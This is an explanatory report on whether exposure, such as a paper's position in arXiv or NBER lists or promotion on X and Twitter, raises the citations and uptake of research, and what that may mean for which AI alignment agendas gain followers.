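# How visibility affects which AI alignment research agendas are adopted

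## What does it mean for an alignment agenda to be adopted, and why might visibility matter?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, especially as the systems grow more capable. Researchers disagree about which problems are hard and which methods could solve them, so the field divides into research agendas. A research agenda is a problem, an approach to it and a reason to think the approach helps, shared by several researchers over several papers. Interpretability researchers, for example, study trained neural networks to find out which internal computations produce their behaviour. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what it means for a system to have goals or to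 reason about itself, and most of it involves no experiments on existing AI.

Alignment research agendas compete for a limited supply of researchers and money. Ideally the most promising would get the most of both. But people can only take up an idea they have come across, and that depends partly on where the idea appeared, who wrote it and who passed it on. Exposure is how many relevant people see a piece of work, whatever the reason. Promotion is anything the author or someone else does deliberately to increase exposure. Uptake is others citing the idea, building on it, funding it, teaching it or changing jobs to work on it. The visibility effect is the part of a paper's uptake that exposure alone causes, with quality held fixed.

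No known experiment has randomised how much exposure alignment papers receive. The evidence on visibility effects comes from medicine, physics, astronomy and machine learning in general, so it applies to alignment only by analogy.

### Four kinds of uptake

Citations are the easiest kind of uptake to count, but they are easy to misread because many don't endorse the cited work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, used a language model to label the citations in 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences. About 21% supported the cited work, 19% contrasted with it and 60% only mentioned it. The "contrasting" label is broad and includes rival methods that the new paper improves on. Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015), in *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, used a narrower category in immunology, counting only citations that reported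 a failed replication, a disagreement or an inconsistency. These made up 2.4% of 762,355 citations. Still, about 7% of the cited papers had received at least one, and those papers were cited more overall than the rest. Criticism tends to go to work that people have noticed, so a high citation count can include a good deal of disagreement.

Even a favorable citation may be weak evidence of influence. In *MUSES*, Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026) asked authors in many fields which earlier works had shaped or inspired their papers, and received answers about 2,295 papers. Where the text citing those works was available, it presented the work as something the paper built on in only 7.6% of cases. Either authors rarely say which works they built on, or their recollections differ from what they wrote at the time. Both possibilities make it harder to infer influence from a reference list.

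Follow-on papers, which extend an agenda's methods or test its claims, are closer to what most people mean by adoption. But careful people will disagree about where an agenda ends, and so about which papers to count. The count also favours agendas that divide easily into paper-sized projects. A researcher with a free software tool and a small model can produce an interpretability paper in a few months, while a theorist may spend years on one result.

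Changing careers is a bigger commitment than citing a paper, which makes headcounts an informative measure of adoption. But people also choose jobs for the salary, the supervisor or the visa. A newcomer who joins the interpretability team at a large company may have chosen the company first and the agenda second. Funding totals have a different weakness as a measure. A handful of grant-makers can decide where most of the money goes, so a total may reflect only a few opinions, compared with hundreds for a citation count. An agenda that needs a lot of computing power will also absorb more money than a theoretical one, even if funders think equally well of both.

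An agenda can therefore score high on one of the four measures and low on another. Five theorists might work on an agenda for a decade and get hardly any citations, while thousands of engineers might cite a popular technique without caring about the alignment problem that motivated it.

### Why a correlation cannot show a visibility effect

Suppose that promoted papers average 30 citations and other papers average 15. Promotion may not account for the whole gap, because authors usually promote the work they are proudest of, and other people share what impresses them. If the promoted papers would have averaged 25 citations without promotion, then visibility added 5 citations and the other 10 come from self-selection, meaning that authors or promoters chose work that would have done better anyway. Nobody can observe how many citations the promoted papers would have received without promotion.

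A paper's quality raises uptake directly, because readers find good papers useful. It also raises exposure, because people share good papers. Reputation raises exposure too, and may change how readers judge what they see. Uptake in turn raises reputation and exposure, so a small early lead can grow. Given these links, we would expect exposure and uptake to be correlated even if exposure had no effect on uptake.

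Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, puts the same difficulty in mathematical form. He starts from a model in which the citations a paper gains at time *t* follow

c(t) ∝ λ(t) · f(t) · C(t)

Here C(t) is the number of citations the paper already has, f(t) describes how interest fades with age, and λ(t) is how strongly the paper itself attracts citations. λ(t) is a product of many factors, including the author's reputation, the journal, novelty and rigour. Doubling the reputation factor has exactly the same effect on citations as doubling the rigour factor, so we can't tell from the citation record alone which factor was responsible. To separate them, we need a case where one factor changes and the others stay the same. Traag used papers that circulated as preprints before a journal published them. Their content stayed roughly the same while the venue changed, and he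 found that the journal affected how often people cited a paper.

### Three study designs

A randomised experiment creates such a change on purpose. Researchers flip a coin for each paper in a set and promote only those that come up heads. Good papers are then equally likely to be in either group, so any difference in uptake beyond what chance would produce must come from the promotion. This design is attractive because researchers don't have to measure the papers' quality.

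Such an experiment needs many papers because citation counts are so uneven. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) reports on a sample of 1,527 machine learning submissions. The average was about 15 citations and the median about 4, but one paper had 979. A single paper like that in a group of 100 would raise the group's average by almost 10. Experiments of this kind are also uncommon. *Twin Papers* (Sato, Yamada and Kashima, 2022) cites one randomised trial, on open access, and notes that most studies of what drives citations are observational.

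In 1991 Phillips and colleagues reported that medical research articles featured in the *New York Times* had received 73% more citations, a figure Traag repeats in his review. The newspaper's journalists may simply have picked better articles. A strike allowed the researchers to test this through a natural experiment, in which chance rather than a researcher determines which articles are publicised. For about three months, the *Times* kept selecting articles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* but did not publicise them to its readers, according to UC San Diego's account of the study. Articles selected during the strike gained no comparable advantage, which suggests that publicity contributed to the extra citations. However, three months of articles is a small sample, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

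Natural experiments can also show the effects of both promotion and chance. On arXiv, a preprint server used by physicists, computer scientists and others, papers near the top of the daily announcement later receive more citations. Dietrich (2008) used submission times in astrophysics to separate authors who aimed for the top from those who got there by luck. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) confirmed and extended the pattern. They attributed most of it to self-promotion, but papers that reached the top by accident also received more citations.

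When chance doesn't determine which papers are promoted, researchers instead match each promoted paper with an unpromoted one that is similar on measured traits. Matching can change the result considerably. Catalini and colleagues first compared papers that had received a negative citation with all other papers, and found a marked relative decline in later citations. When they compared them with papers of similar age and citation history, most of that decline disappeared, and only a small penalty remained eight or more years later.

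Matching cannot balance traits that nobody measured. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied machine learning papers shared by two popular accounts on X. The researchers matched each paper to an unshared one by year, venue, topic, number of authors and the authors' citation records, using year and venue as proxies for quality. As a check, they compared peer review scores for the 939 of 7,222 pairs that had them and found no significant difference. This offers some reassurance, but they list novelty and hype among the things they could not measure, and someone choosing papers to share with a large audience would presumably look for both.

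### How good are the stand-ins for quality?

The matched comparison is only as reliable as its measure of quality, and quality can't be observed directly. Traag calls this the fundamental problem of research evaluation: citations and review scores are both indicators of quality, but other factors also influence them.

In machine learning, review scores and citation rates mostly don't agree, as they would if both tracked quality closely. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation between them of 0.148 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) for 4,920 accepted papers at ICLR, a leading conference, and of about 0.1 or less at NeurIPS, another. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) found no correlation among the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014, though they did find one among the papers it rejected.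 In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) compared ICLR scores with a citation-based measure of how far a paper disrupts the work before it, and found no relationship.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a seemingly more encouraging result, a correlation of 0.568 between scores and citations across 126 papers. It also cites earlier work that found correlations of only 0.17 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn ones. Acceptance may explain part of the higher correlation, since high scores get papers into the conference, which gives them exposure.

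Authors seem to know things about their papers that reviewers miss. Su and colleagues asked researchers who had submitted several papers to ICML, a third large conference, in 2023 to rank their own submissions. The top-ranked papers went on to receive about twice as many citations as the bottom-ranked ones, and a gap remained between papers with similar review scores. This is a problem for studies that match papers on review scores, because if authors promote their favourites, a promoted paper will tend to receive more citations than its match even where promotion has no effect. But authors may also have promoted the papers they ranked first, in which case some of the difference in citations is a visibility effect. The team adjusted for early preprints and self-citation, but neither measures how much an author promoted a paper.

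### Merton's Matthew effect

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that reputation distorts how scientists give credit. He drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that when a famous and an unknown scientist wrote a paper together, or made the same discovery independently, the famous one got most of the credit. The Matthew effect is the tendency of credit to go to those who already have it. Merton named it after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "unto every one that hath shall be given." He thought the laureates were believable witnesses because they benefited from the bias they described.

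Merton separated the reward system of science, where the effect harms unknown researchers, from its communication system, where it can be useful. Scientists in the 1960s already faced far more literature than they could read. In one survey he cites, about half of the research reports in core psychology journals were each read by 1% or less of psychologists. With so much to choose from, an author's name is a reasonable cue, since people who have done important work before are more likely to do it again. Psychologists based between 15% and 23% of their choices of what to read on who the author was. Concentrated attention also lets a field quickly absorb a new result that might go unnoticed if it were scattered among obscure authors.

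However, an author's fame can be a self-confirming cue, because readers expect more from a famous author, read more carefully and so get more out of the paper. Merton warned that this effect could become an "idol of authority". He retold the story of a committee that rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing, then accepted it after learning that he had written it. Merton admitted that he had little more than anecdotes to show how often such things happened.

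### Why alignment may be more exposed

Merton's defence of reputation works best where past success is a good guide, which requires a field to learn fairly soon who was right. In much of machine learning, researchers can recognise a better method by its benchmark scores within weeks. Alignment researchers can test parts of their agendas on current models, but many of the central claims concern systems more capable than any that exist, such as the claim that debate would keep a system honest even when it is far more capable than its judges. Until such claims are settled, an agenda can gain followers for years because of its plausibility and its advocates, and a reputation in the field may rest more on earlier attention than on earlier success.

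The field is also small. One estimate for 2025 put technical AI safety, a somewhat wider category, at around 600 full-time workers, though it left out many academics. In a group of that size, a few prominent people can redirect a noticeable share of the effort. But the field's small size could also make visibility matter less, since specialists who know one another may find good work without anyone promoting it.

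Finally, much alignment work appears as forum posts, company reports and preprints that no journal or conference has reviewed. Review scores track later citations only loosely, so losing the reviewers' verdict may matter less than it seems. But formal review also obliges a few people to read a paper by authors they have never heard of, whereas nobody has to read a forum post.

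## Does a paper's position in a list affect how often it is cited?

Researchers often learn about new papers from a daily or weekly list, and few read every entry in a long list with equal care. When a paper reaches the top by chance, any extra citations it receives are due to its visibility. The studies that measure this effect come from physics and economics.

### arXiv's daily lists

Between 2002 and 2004, arXiv closed each weekday's batch of submissions at 16:00 US Eastern time and announced the papers at 20:00, by email and on a web page. It listed them roughly in order of arrival, so the first paper to arrive after one day's deadline headed the next day's list. The astrophysics list averaged about 30 papers, each with its full abstract, and only the first two fitted on a standard screen. Someone who later found a paper through a search couldn't tell its original position, so any effect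 of position on citations must have begun with the people who saw the list when it was new.

Many authors evidently wanted their papers at the top of arXiv's list. In the ten minutes after the deadline, arXiv received five times as many astrophysics papers as in any ten-minute period outside the first half hour. Dietrich (2007) noticed this rush in *The Importance of Being First* and found that papers in first place averaged 89.8 citations, against 44.6 for those in positions 10 to 40. Both averages are far higher than a typical paper's count because Dietrich included only papers ranked by citations between about the top 1% and the top 14% of each group. In the same data, Haque and Ginsparg later found median citation counts of 10 for first place and 4 for positions 10 to 40.

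Dietrich found the same pattern among European papers, where it was even stronger, so geography alone did not seem to explain it. Geography could have mattered because American papers were more often highly cited and the deadline fell in working hours in the United States but late in the evening in Europe. A European author usually had to upload outside working hours to reach the top, which suggested that authors were making a special effort for their best papers. Dietrich could not yet tell how much of the advantage came from authors choosing to put their best papers at the top and how much from those papers being seen, because arXiv's administrators believed they had not kept the original submission times.

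### Splitting the advantage in two

arXiv staff then recovered the times from server logs. Dietrich (2008) used them to compare three groups of papers by authors in the Americas. Papers that reached the first three positions after arriving within five minutes of the deadline averaged 34.4 citations. Those that reached the same positions despite arriving more than 90 minutes after it averaged 26.2, and papers in positions 26 to 30 averaged 22.0.

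Haque and Ginsparg took a similar approach with 23,165 astrophysics papers, but compared medians, which a few famous papers cannot distort. They treated the 1,049 papers that arrived within 10 minutes of the deadline as self-promoted. They assumed that authors who submitted after the first 30 minutes didn't care about position, and left out the 643 in between because the authors' intentions were unclear. By August 2008, when the papers were at least three and a half years old, the early ones had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for the late ones.

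That gap mixes self-selection with visibility, since the early papers were their authors' favourites and also had the best positions. To separate the two, Haque and Ginsparg looked at late papers that reached the top anyway. This could happen when few authors rushed to submit, or when arXiv staff removed a paper and those below it moved up. The 930 late papers in the first three positions had a median of 12 citations, compared with 9 for papers in positions 10 to 40.

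The rise in median citations from 9 to 12 is an estimate of the visibility effect. The rise from 12 to 20 is an estimate of self-selection, because about 90% of the early papers were also in the first three positions and so had similar exposure. Visibility therefore accounts for about 3 of the 11 extra citations, and self-selection for about 8. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and exposure may multiply a paper's citations instead of adding a fixed number. But self-selection is still the larger effect if the two multiply, because visibility raises the median by a third and self-selection then raises it by two thirds. Dietrich's averages divide similarly, into 4.2 citations from visibility and 8.2 from self-selection.

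Haque and Ginsparg also studied the first position in the list separately, in astrophysics, high-energy physics theory (which includes string theory) and high-energy physics phenomenology (which is closer to experiment).

| Field | Advantage of all papers in first place | Advantage of papers there by chance | Share of first-place papers submitted early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% | 66% |
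| High-energy theory | 50% | 38% | 31% |
| High-energy phenomenology | 100% | 71% | 36% |

Each advantage is the difference in median citations between papers in first place and papers lower down the list. In all three fields, papers that reached first place by chance had more than half of the overall advantage. Visibility therefore seems to be the larger part, because many papers in first place weren't self-promoted and self-selection raised the citations of only some of them. Among papers whose authors aimed for the top, self-selection had a larger effect than visibility. In phenomenology, the median was 20 citations for early papers in first place, 12 for papers there by chance and 7 for papers lower down.

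The 44% figure for astrophysics is also less certain than the comparison of 12 with 9. It is based on only 147 papers, too few to show a statistically significant difference between papers that were listed first by chance and those listed fifth by chance.

Self-selection may include more than the quality of the paper. Early submitters took more care over their listings. They wrote longer abstracts, and 63% gave their institutions, compared with 43% of other submitters. An author who times an upload to the minute may also email colleagues or give more talks about the paper. This method would attribute any resulting citations to self-selection, even though exposure caused them.

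### Did late papers reach the top by chance?

The estimates of visibility's effect assume that late papers at the top of the list were no better than late papers elsewhere. Time zones could make that false, because papers from different continents tend to arrive at different hours, which affects their position, and citation counts also differ by continent. In high-energy theory, North American papers had a median of 13 citations and European papers had 8. Haque and Ginsparg checked for this in *Last but not Least* (2010) by comparing, within each region, papers that reached first place by chance with papers in the middle of the list.

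The advantage remained in phenomenology, where North American papers had medians of 14 in first place and 8 in the middle, and European papers had 12 and 6. Among theory papers, it was clear only for European ones, which had medians of 12 and 8. North American papers had 12 and 11, and Asian papers had 8 in both places. Most of the apparent visibility effect in theory therefore came from Europeans, who had usually uploaded long after normal working hours. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that researchers who habitually work late may be cited more wherever their papers are listed. If so, the 38% for theory overstates the visibility effect. This problem is less serious for Dietrich's second study, which left out European authors and still found an advantage for late papers at the top.

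Download records also support a visibility effect. In astrophysics, papers in first place by chance had 53% more early downloads than papers lower down. The difference was 44% in theory and 46% in phenomenology. The effect on citations in phenomenology was larger, at 71%, although we would expect it to be smaller because only some readers go on to cite a paper. The first few citations may have attracted others, or the 71% may be partly luck.

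### The other end of the list

The 2010 paper also found an advantage for papers at the bottom of the list in both areas of high-energy physics. In phenomenology, papers in last place had a median of 12 citations, the same as papers that landed in first place by chance and twice the median for papers in the middle. One reason may be that nearly a fifth of web readers in these areas used a page that showed the day's papers in reverse order. Other readers may have skimmed the middle and paid attention again as they neared the end.

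Self-selection could in theory play a part here too. Last-place papers submitted in the final 20 minutes before the deadline had a median of 19.5 citations, more than other last-place papers. Haque and Ginsparg speculate that busier and better-known researchers were more likely to submit at the last minute, or that authors in a competitive field were hurrying to establish priority.

Alignment preprints usually appear in arXiv's computer science sections, where about 85% of web readers saw the list in reverse, with arXiv's last paper at the top. Even if findings from physics are a good guide to how people read lists, they don't show which end of the list gave alignment preprints an advantage.

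### Economics papers in a weekly email

Authors could aim for a position in arXiv's list, but this was much harder in one list of economics papers. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of prominent economists in North America, emails its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers every Monday. Until September 2015, it listed them by number, and each paper got its number when staff finished checking such things as the authors' financial disclosures. Authors couldn't predict how long this would take, and the employee who compiled the list said no author had ever asked about placement.

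Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, compared papers listed in the same week and found that the first one received 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. Position was not significantly related to the authors' citation records or to how many earlier papers they had written. It was related to the day of submission and the length of the delay, but neither predicted citations. The 27% difference in citations is close to the 33% difference in astrophysics (12 versus 9 citations). The 27% estimate is imprecise, though, and the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 50%. Papers in second or last place had no clear advantage in citations.

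For *Being in the Right Place* (2018), Harris, Novarese and Wilson ran a five-month experiment on New Economics Papers, a free alert service whose editors try to put the most interesting papers first. They randomised the order of papers in about a third of the alerts without telling subscribers. The first paper received 57% more downloads than the average paper in the editors' order and 42% more in the random order, so most of the advantage came from position rather than the editors' choices.

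Subscribers may have clicked on the first paper because they trusted the editors to put the best one there, but that would not explain why the last paper in the shuffled alerts also received 23% more downloads than average. The experiment measured only downloads, not whether the extra readers went on to cite the papers.

### What a random order can and cannot fix

In response to the findings about its list, the NBER announced in September 2015 that every subscriber would get the papers in a separate random order, according to Quartz's *Data-shamed, economists are turning an influential email into an experiment about bias*. Each week's papers would then all appear in each position for roughly the same number of people, so researchers could no longer learn much about the effect of position from citations. They would need to know which order each subscriber saw and which papers that person opened.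 Quartz expected the change to produce new data on how order affects readers, but no study of the results seems to have appeared.

Each reader needs a separate order because if arXiv shuffled its list once a day and sent everyone the same result, some paper would still be first for the whole field. Dietrich pointed out in the first study that the visibility effect would then be just as large, but assigned at random. Authors could no longer gain it by timing their uploads, but a good paper could still get less attention because of bad luck.

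Shuffling also removes a useful hint to readers. On arXiv, papers whose authors competed for the top went on to receive more citations, so their position told readers something about them. Haque and Ginsparg report that some arXiv users objected to a random order for this reason. The same objection would apply to shuffling a forum front page that ranks posts by readers' votes. How useful the hint is depends on whether authors are choosing their best work or the same ambitious people rush to submit everything they write, and the arXiv data don't settle that.

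Changing the order of a list doesn't give readers more time. Dietrich argued that the real problem is that researchers miss relevant papers, and that with a random order each reader would just miss different ones. Lusher, Yang and Carrell (2023), in *Congestion on the information superhighway*, measured how the number of papers in the NBER's weekly releases affects citations. Their estimate implies that when the number of papers in a week doubles, each receives about 5% fewer citations. (They give 7.5%, but in their model that is closer to the effect of nearly tripling the number.) Papers by highly cited authors were affected at least as much as the rest. Authors whose papers lose the top position in a list can also still seek attention elsewhere, for example on social media.

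Shorter lists help more with crowding. arXiv divided astrophysics into six sections in January 2009, although the larger ones still averaged more than ten new papers a day. Haque and Ginsparg preferred personalised lists, which order papers by each reader's stated interests and past reading. Different readers would then see different papers first, so no paper would get the whole field's attention just because of its position.

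But a personalised list needs some way to guess what is relevant. Arxivsorter, a tool that Dietrich recommended, asked readers to name a few authors and then ranked new papers by how closely their authors were connected to the named ones through co-authorship. This is a sensible guide to a reader's existing interests, but it is much less help to a newcomer who has never written a paper with anyone in the network. Dietrich acknowledged that a small percentage of authors had no connection to the main group.

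## Does promotion on social media cause more citations or better careers?

Machine learning papers shared by two popular social media accounts have collected around twice as many citations as similar papers. Randomised trials in medicine and the life sciences suggest a much smaller effect, perhaps 10%, but they were too small to distinguish that from no effect. In another experiment, economists looking for jobs received more campus visits when established colleagues promoted their work.

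### Two popular accounts in machine learning

Weissburg and colleagues looked for people on X who regularly shared other researchers' new preprints with a large audience. Only AK and Aran Komatsuzaki met their criteria. Half of the papers these two shared had been on arXiv for less than a day, and 95% for less than a week. This nearly rules out reverse causation, in which people share a paper because it already has many citations.

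The researchers compared each shared paper with a matched unshared paper from the same year and venue whose authors had similar citation records. To match papers by topic, they used a language model to convert each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and compared the embeddings.

The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the papers paired with them. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. But AK and Komatsuzaki may simply be good at recognising papers that will do well.

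To check for this, the researchers used review scores as a negative control, meaning an outcome that the treatment should not affect but that hidden differences between the groups would. If the shared papers were better in ways that the matching missed, reviewers should have given them higher scores. The researchers therefore subtracted any gap in scores from the gap in citations:

effect = (C₁ − C₀) − (R₁ − R₀)

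C₁ and C₀ are the proportions of shared and unshared papers that were highly cited, and R₁ and R₀ are the corresponding proportions that reviewers rated highly. Before the subtraction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the top half for citations, 16 points more likely to be in the top quarter and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The adjusted effects were smaller, but all remained statistically significant.

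In relative terms, sharing seems to do more for the most highly cited papers, although Weissburg and colleagues conclude that it does less. If they set the thresholds using both groups together, a gap of 9 points means that about 14.5% of shared papers reached the top tenth, compared with 5.5% of the others, a ratio of about 2.6. For the top half, the figures are 59.5% and 40.5%, a ratio of about 1.5.

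The subtraction removes the hidden differences only if they affect scores and citations by the same amount. This is doubtful, because review scores barely predict citations among accepted machine learning papers. Someone good at judging what other researchers will find exciting could pick papers that become highly cited but that reviewers rate no higher than others. The subtraction would then leave most of the self-selection in place.

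The scores are also a limited check on the matching because they were available for only 13% of the pairs, although citations in this subset did not differ significantly from those in the full sample. Both papers in a pair had also appeared at the same venue, so reviewers had screened out many of the weaker submissions. The adjustment could also be too large. AK and Komatsuzaki often shared preprints before the conference had made its decision, so some reviewers may have seen the publicity. If it raised their scores, the subtraction removed part of a real effect.

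Evidence from Twitter as a whole makes self-selection more plausible. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared 20.9 million papers from 2012 to 2019 with records of who tweeted about them. It counted a paper as novel if it cited combinations of earlier work that rarely appear together. Novel papers were more likely to receive tweets, even in the year of publication and even when tweets by their own authors were excluded. Novelty is one of the traits Weissburg and colleagues could not measure. Yang's team also found that scientists with the most followers were especially likely to tweet about highly cited papers. The people best able to promote a paper may therefore also be the most selective, which would make it harder to separate their influence from their judgement.

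### Tweets about computer science and physics papers

In *Effects of Research Paper Promotion via ArXiv and X*, Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz (2025) studied tweets by anyone, including automated accounts. They estimated that promotion on X added 44.4 citations over five years to a computer science paper (58% of the average for the field) and 6.9 to a physics paper (29%).

Their method, doubly robust estimation, combines two statistical models. The outcome model predicts a paper's citations from whether anyone tweeted about it and from traits such as its venue, subfield, publication date and authors' records. Researchers can use it to predict each paper's citations with and without a tweet. The treatment model predicts how likely a paper with those traits was to receive a tweet. For each paper that had a 10% chance of a tweet and received one, there should be about nine similar papers that received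 none, so the tweeted paper gets ten times the usual weight to represent all ten.

In the simplest version of the method, the estimated effect is the average, over all papers, of

m₁ − m₀ + A(Y − m₁)/e − (1 − A)(Y − m₀)/(1 − e)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the outcome model's predictions of the paper's citation count with and without a tweet, and Y is the actual count. A is 1 if the paper received a tweet and 0 otherwise, and e is the treatment model's predicted chance that it received one. The first two terms are the outcome model's estimate, and the last two use the treatment model to correct its errors. If either model is right, the corrected estimate is right on average, which is why statisticians call the method doubly robust. Bagchi and colleagues used a more elaborate version that builds the correction into the outcome model's predictions.

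Using two models does not correct for information that both lack. The team had no measure of an individual paper's quality, only indirect signs such as the conference's rating and the authors' earlier citations. They also counted a paper as promoted if it was tweeted at any time, reasoning that most tweets appear within about a day of publication. When the first tweet came later, the paper's success may have prompted it.

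Another problem is that the method needs tweeted and untweeted papers that resemble each other. Given one of each at random, the treatment model would have picked out the tweeted paper 97% of the time in computer science and 99% of the time in physics. These figures are high partly because the model included traits of the tweets themselves, such as the total number of followers of everyone who tweeted about the paper, which is zero for every untweeted paper. With so few comparable papers, the estimate depends heavily on the outcome model, which explained only about a fifth of the variation in citations in each field.

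The estimated effect of tweets grew over the first four years in computer science but not in physics. This difference is harder to dismiss, because the team used the same method for both fields. Bagchi and colleagues take the difference as a sign that word of mouth matters more in computer science. Alternatively, choosing what to tweet about may have involved more self-selection there.

The team also estimated that posting a computer science paper on arXiv before the conference added 21 citations, with a margin of error of 17. Every paper AK and Komatsuzaki shared was a preprint, but the paper it was compared with only had to be free to read. Early posting, rather than the tweet, may therefore explain some of the gap in citations.

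Bagchi and colleagues included only papers from 2017 or earlier, to allow five years for citations. Far more AI papers are published now. A tweet might therefore have a larger effect today, because readers have more papers to choose from, or a smaller one, because so many papers are tweeted.

### What happens when researchers promote papers at random

*Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research* (Peoples, Midway and colleagues, 2016) found that, among 1,599 ecology articles in twenty journals, those with more tweets received more citations. However, the number of followers those tweets could reach did not predict citations. If tweets worked by exposing papers to more people, we would expect audience size to matter.

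*Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run by eleven scientists with large Twitter followings, averaging about 15,000 at the start. Each scientist chose a journal in ecology, marine science or a related field. Every month for ten months, a coordinator randomly drew five new articles from each journal, one for the scientist to tweet about and four to leave alone. This produced 110 tweeted articles and 440 controls. The scientists wrote their tweets as they normally would and didn't tell their followers about the experiment.

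On the day of the tweet, the promoted articles had 3.9 times as many downloads as the controls in the five journals that provided data. Three years later, people had tweeted about them twice as often as about the controls. The promoted articles averaged 13.4 citations on Google Scholar, 12% more than the controls' 12.0. On Web of Science, which counts fewer sources, they averaged 8.6, 7% more than the controls' 8.0. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning chance alone could easily have produced it.

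Branch and colleagues' conclusion that the scientific literature seems resilient to attempts to game attention on social media is too strong. Their p-values imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −11% to +34% for the effect of tweets on Google Scholar citations, so the results are compatible with no effect, but also with one as large as that of reaching the top of arXiv's astrophysics list by chance. The results count against the idea that an ordinary tweet by a well-followed ecologist doubles a paper's citations.

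### Why the trials needed thousands of papers

Statistical power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result if an effect of a certain size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a trial with two equal groups, the number of papers needed in each is about

n = 15.7 × σ² / d²

where d is the difference in average citations that researchers want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much citations vary from paper to paper. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many papers.

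The European Society of Cardiology ran a trial with 694 papers from its journals, 347 in each group. In The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, the publishing consultant Phil Davis calculated that detecting a difference of one citation after two years would take 3,347 papers in each group, assuming a standard deviation of 14.6 citations. With only 347, the trial had about a 15% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

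Low power also makes significant results likely to overstate the effect. In a trial of that size, a difference would have to be at least about 2.2 citations to be significant. If the true effect were one citation, the result would be significant only if chance more than doubled the measured difference. Davis suggests this may be why the society's estimate fell from 43% in its preliminary report to 12% in the final one.

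Branch and colleagues increased their trial's statistical power by following four controls for every tweeted paper, since controls require no extra tweeting. To see how much bigger the trial should have been, they duplicated their data until the differences became significant. This took 330 tweeted papers for Google Scholar and 770 for Web of Science. With four controls each, the 770 tweeted papers would make a trial of 3,850 papers, which is the source of the "almost 4,000" figure in Times Higher Education's *Social media posts about research ‘fail to boost citations’* (2024). Even a trial of that size would have only about 50% power, because if the true effect is 7%, chance will push the estimate below 7%, and therefore short of significance, about half the time. Raising the power to 80% would take more than twice as many papers, nearly 9,000.

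Weissburg and colleagues had more than 7,000 pairs, enough to detect a small difference. But a large sample doesn't remove self-selection. It only makes the estimate of the combined effect of promotion and self-selection more precise.

### Doubts about the positive trials

The European Society of Cardiology reported that promoted papers received 12% more citations, with a confidence interval of 8% to 15%. That range is remarkably narrow for 694 papers. Davis (2022), in *Desperately Seeking (Statistical) Significance*, obtained the data and traced the narrow range to the society's use of Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of citations (the standard deviation squared) equals their average. If papers average nine citations, for example, the standard deviation should be only three. Real citation counts vary far more, so the method made the estimate look much more certain than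 it was.

Davis tried a model that allows for the extra variation. The estimate hardly changed, at 13%, but the confidence interval now ran from −5% to 33%. A simple comparison of averages was not significant either. The promoted papers were also free to read for 24 hours, so any real effect may not be due to the tweets alone.

A trial in thoracic surgery reported a much larger effect. In June 2018, Luc and colleagues promoted 56 of 112 papers by posting each one from a single account and having other members of a surgeons' network repost it. The promoted papers reportedly gained an average of 3.1 citations in a year, compared with 0.7 for the others. Davis (2020), in *Intention to Tweet*, questioned the findings after Luc and colleagues did not say which database their citations came from or share their data.

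Davis then rebuilt the dataset from a published list of the papers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Tweeting Study Yields No Benefit* (2020) reports that the promoted papers averaged 5.5 citations about 2.4 years after publication and the controls 4.9, a difference that was not significant. The sample also included 16 editorials and 3 reviews, although the trial was supposed to cover only original research.

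Luc and two co-authors stood by their results. According to *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally* (Davis, 2020), they argued that nobody could recreate their data because citation counts change and Davis had collected them at a different time. But citations accumulate, so if the promoted papers had been 2.4 citations ahead after a year, the controls would have needed to gain about 1.8 more citations than the promoted papers afterwards to reduce the gap to 0.6. There is no obvious reason why they would, so the original result is hard to trust without the data.

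The remaining trials are less controversial, but also small. Tonia and colleagues promoted half of 130 public health papers on their journal's blog, Facebook page and Twitter account. The Twitter account had only 403 followers at the start. Researchers ran a much more intensive campaign for 24 papers at the headache journal *Cephalalgia*, with press releases, custom graphics and posts on several sites. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* (2024), a journal promoted 89 of 177 papers with one post each. The table compares these trials, using Davis's figures for thoracic surgery.

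| Field | Promoted papers | Control papers | Difference in average citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 347 | 347 | +12% to +13% |
| Ecology and related fields | 110 | 440 | +7% to +12% |
| Neurosurgery | 89 | 88 | −25% |
| Public health | 65 | 65 | +13% |
| Thoracic surgery | 56 | 56 | +12% |
| Headache medicine | 24 | 24 | +11% to +19% |

The ranges reflect different citation databases or, for cardiology, different statistical models. The headache researchers reported a significant difference in two of their three databases. That is surprising with only 24 papers in each group, and suggests that either citations varied unusually little or the analysis understated the variation.

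Five of the six trials point to an increase of around 10%. A rough average that excludes the headache trial and gives more weight to more precise results is also about 10%, with a confidence interval of about −2% to +24%. A small benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the trials don't establish it. The average could be too high if researchers were less likely to publish trials that found no effect.

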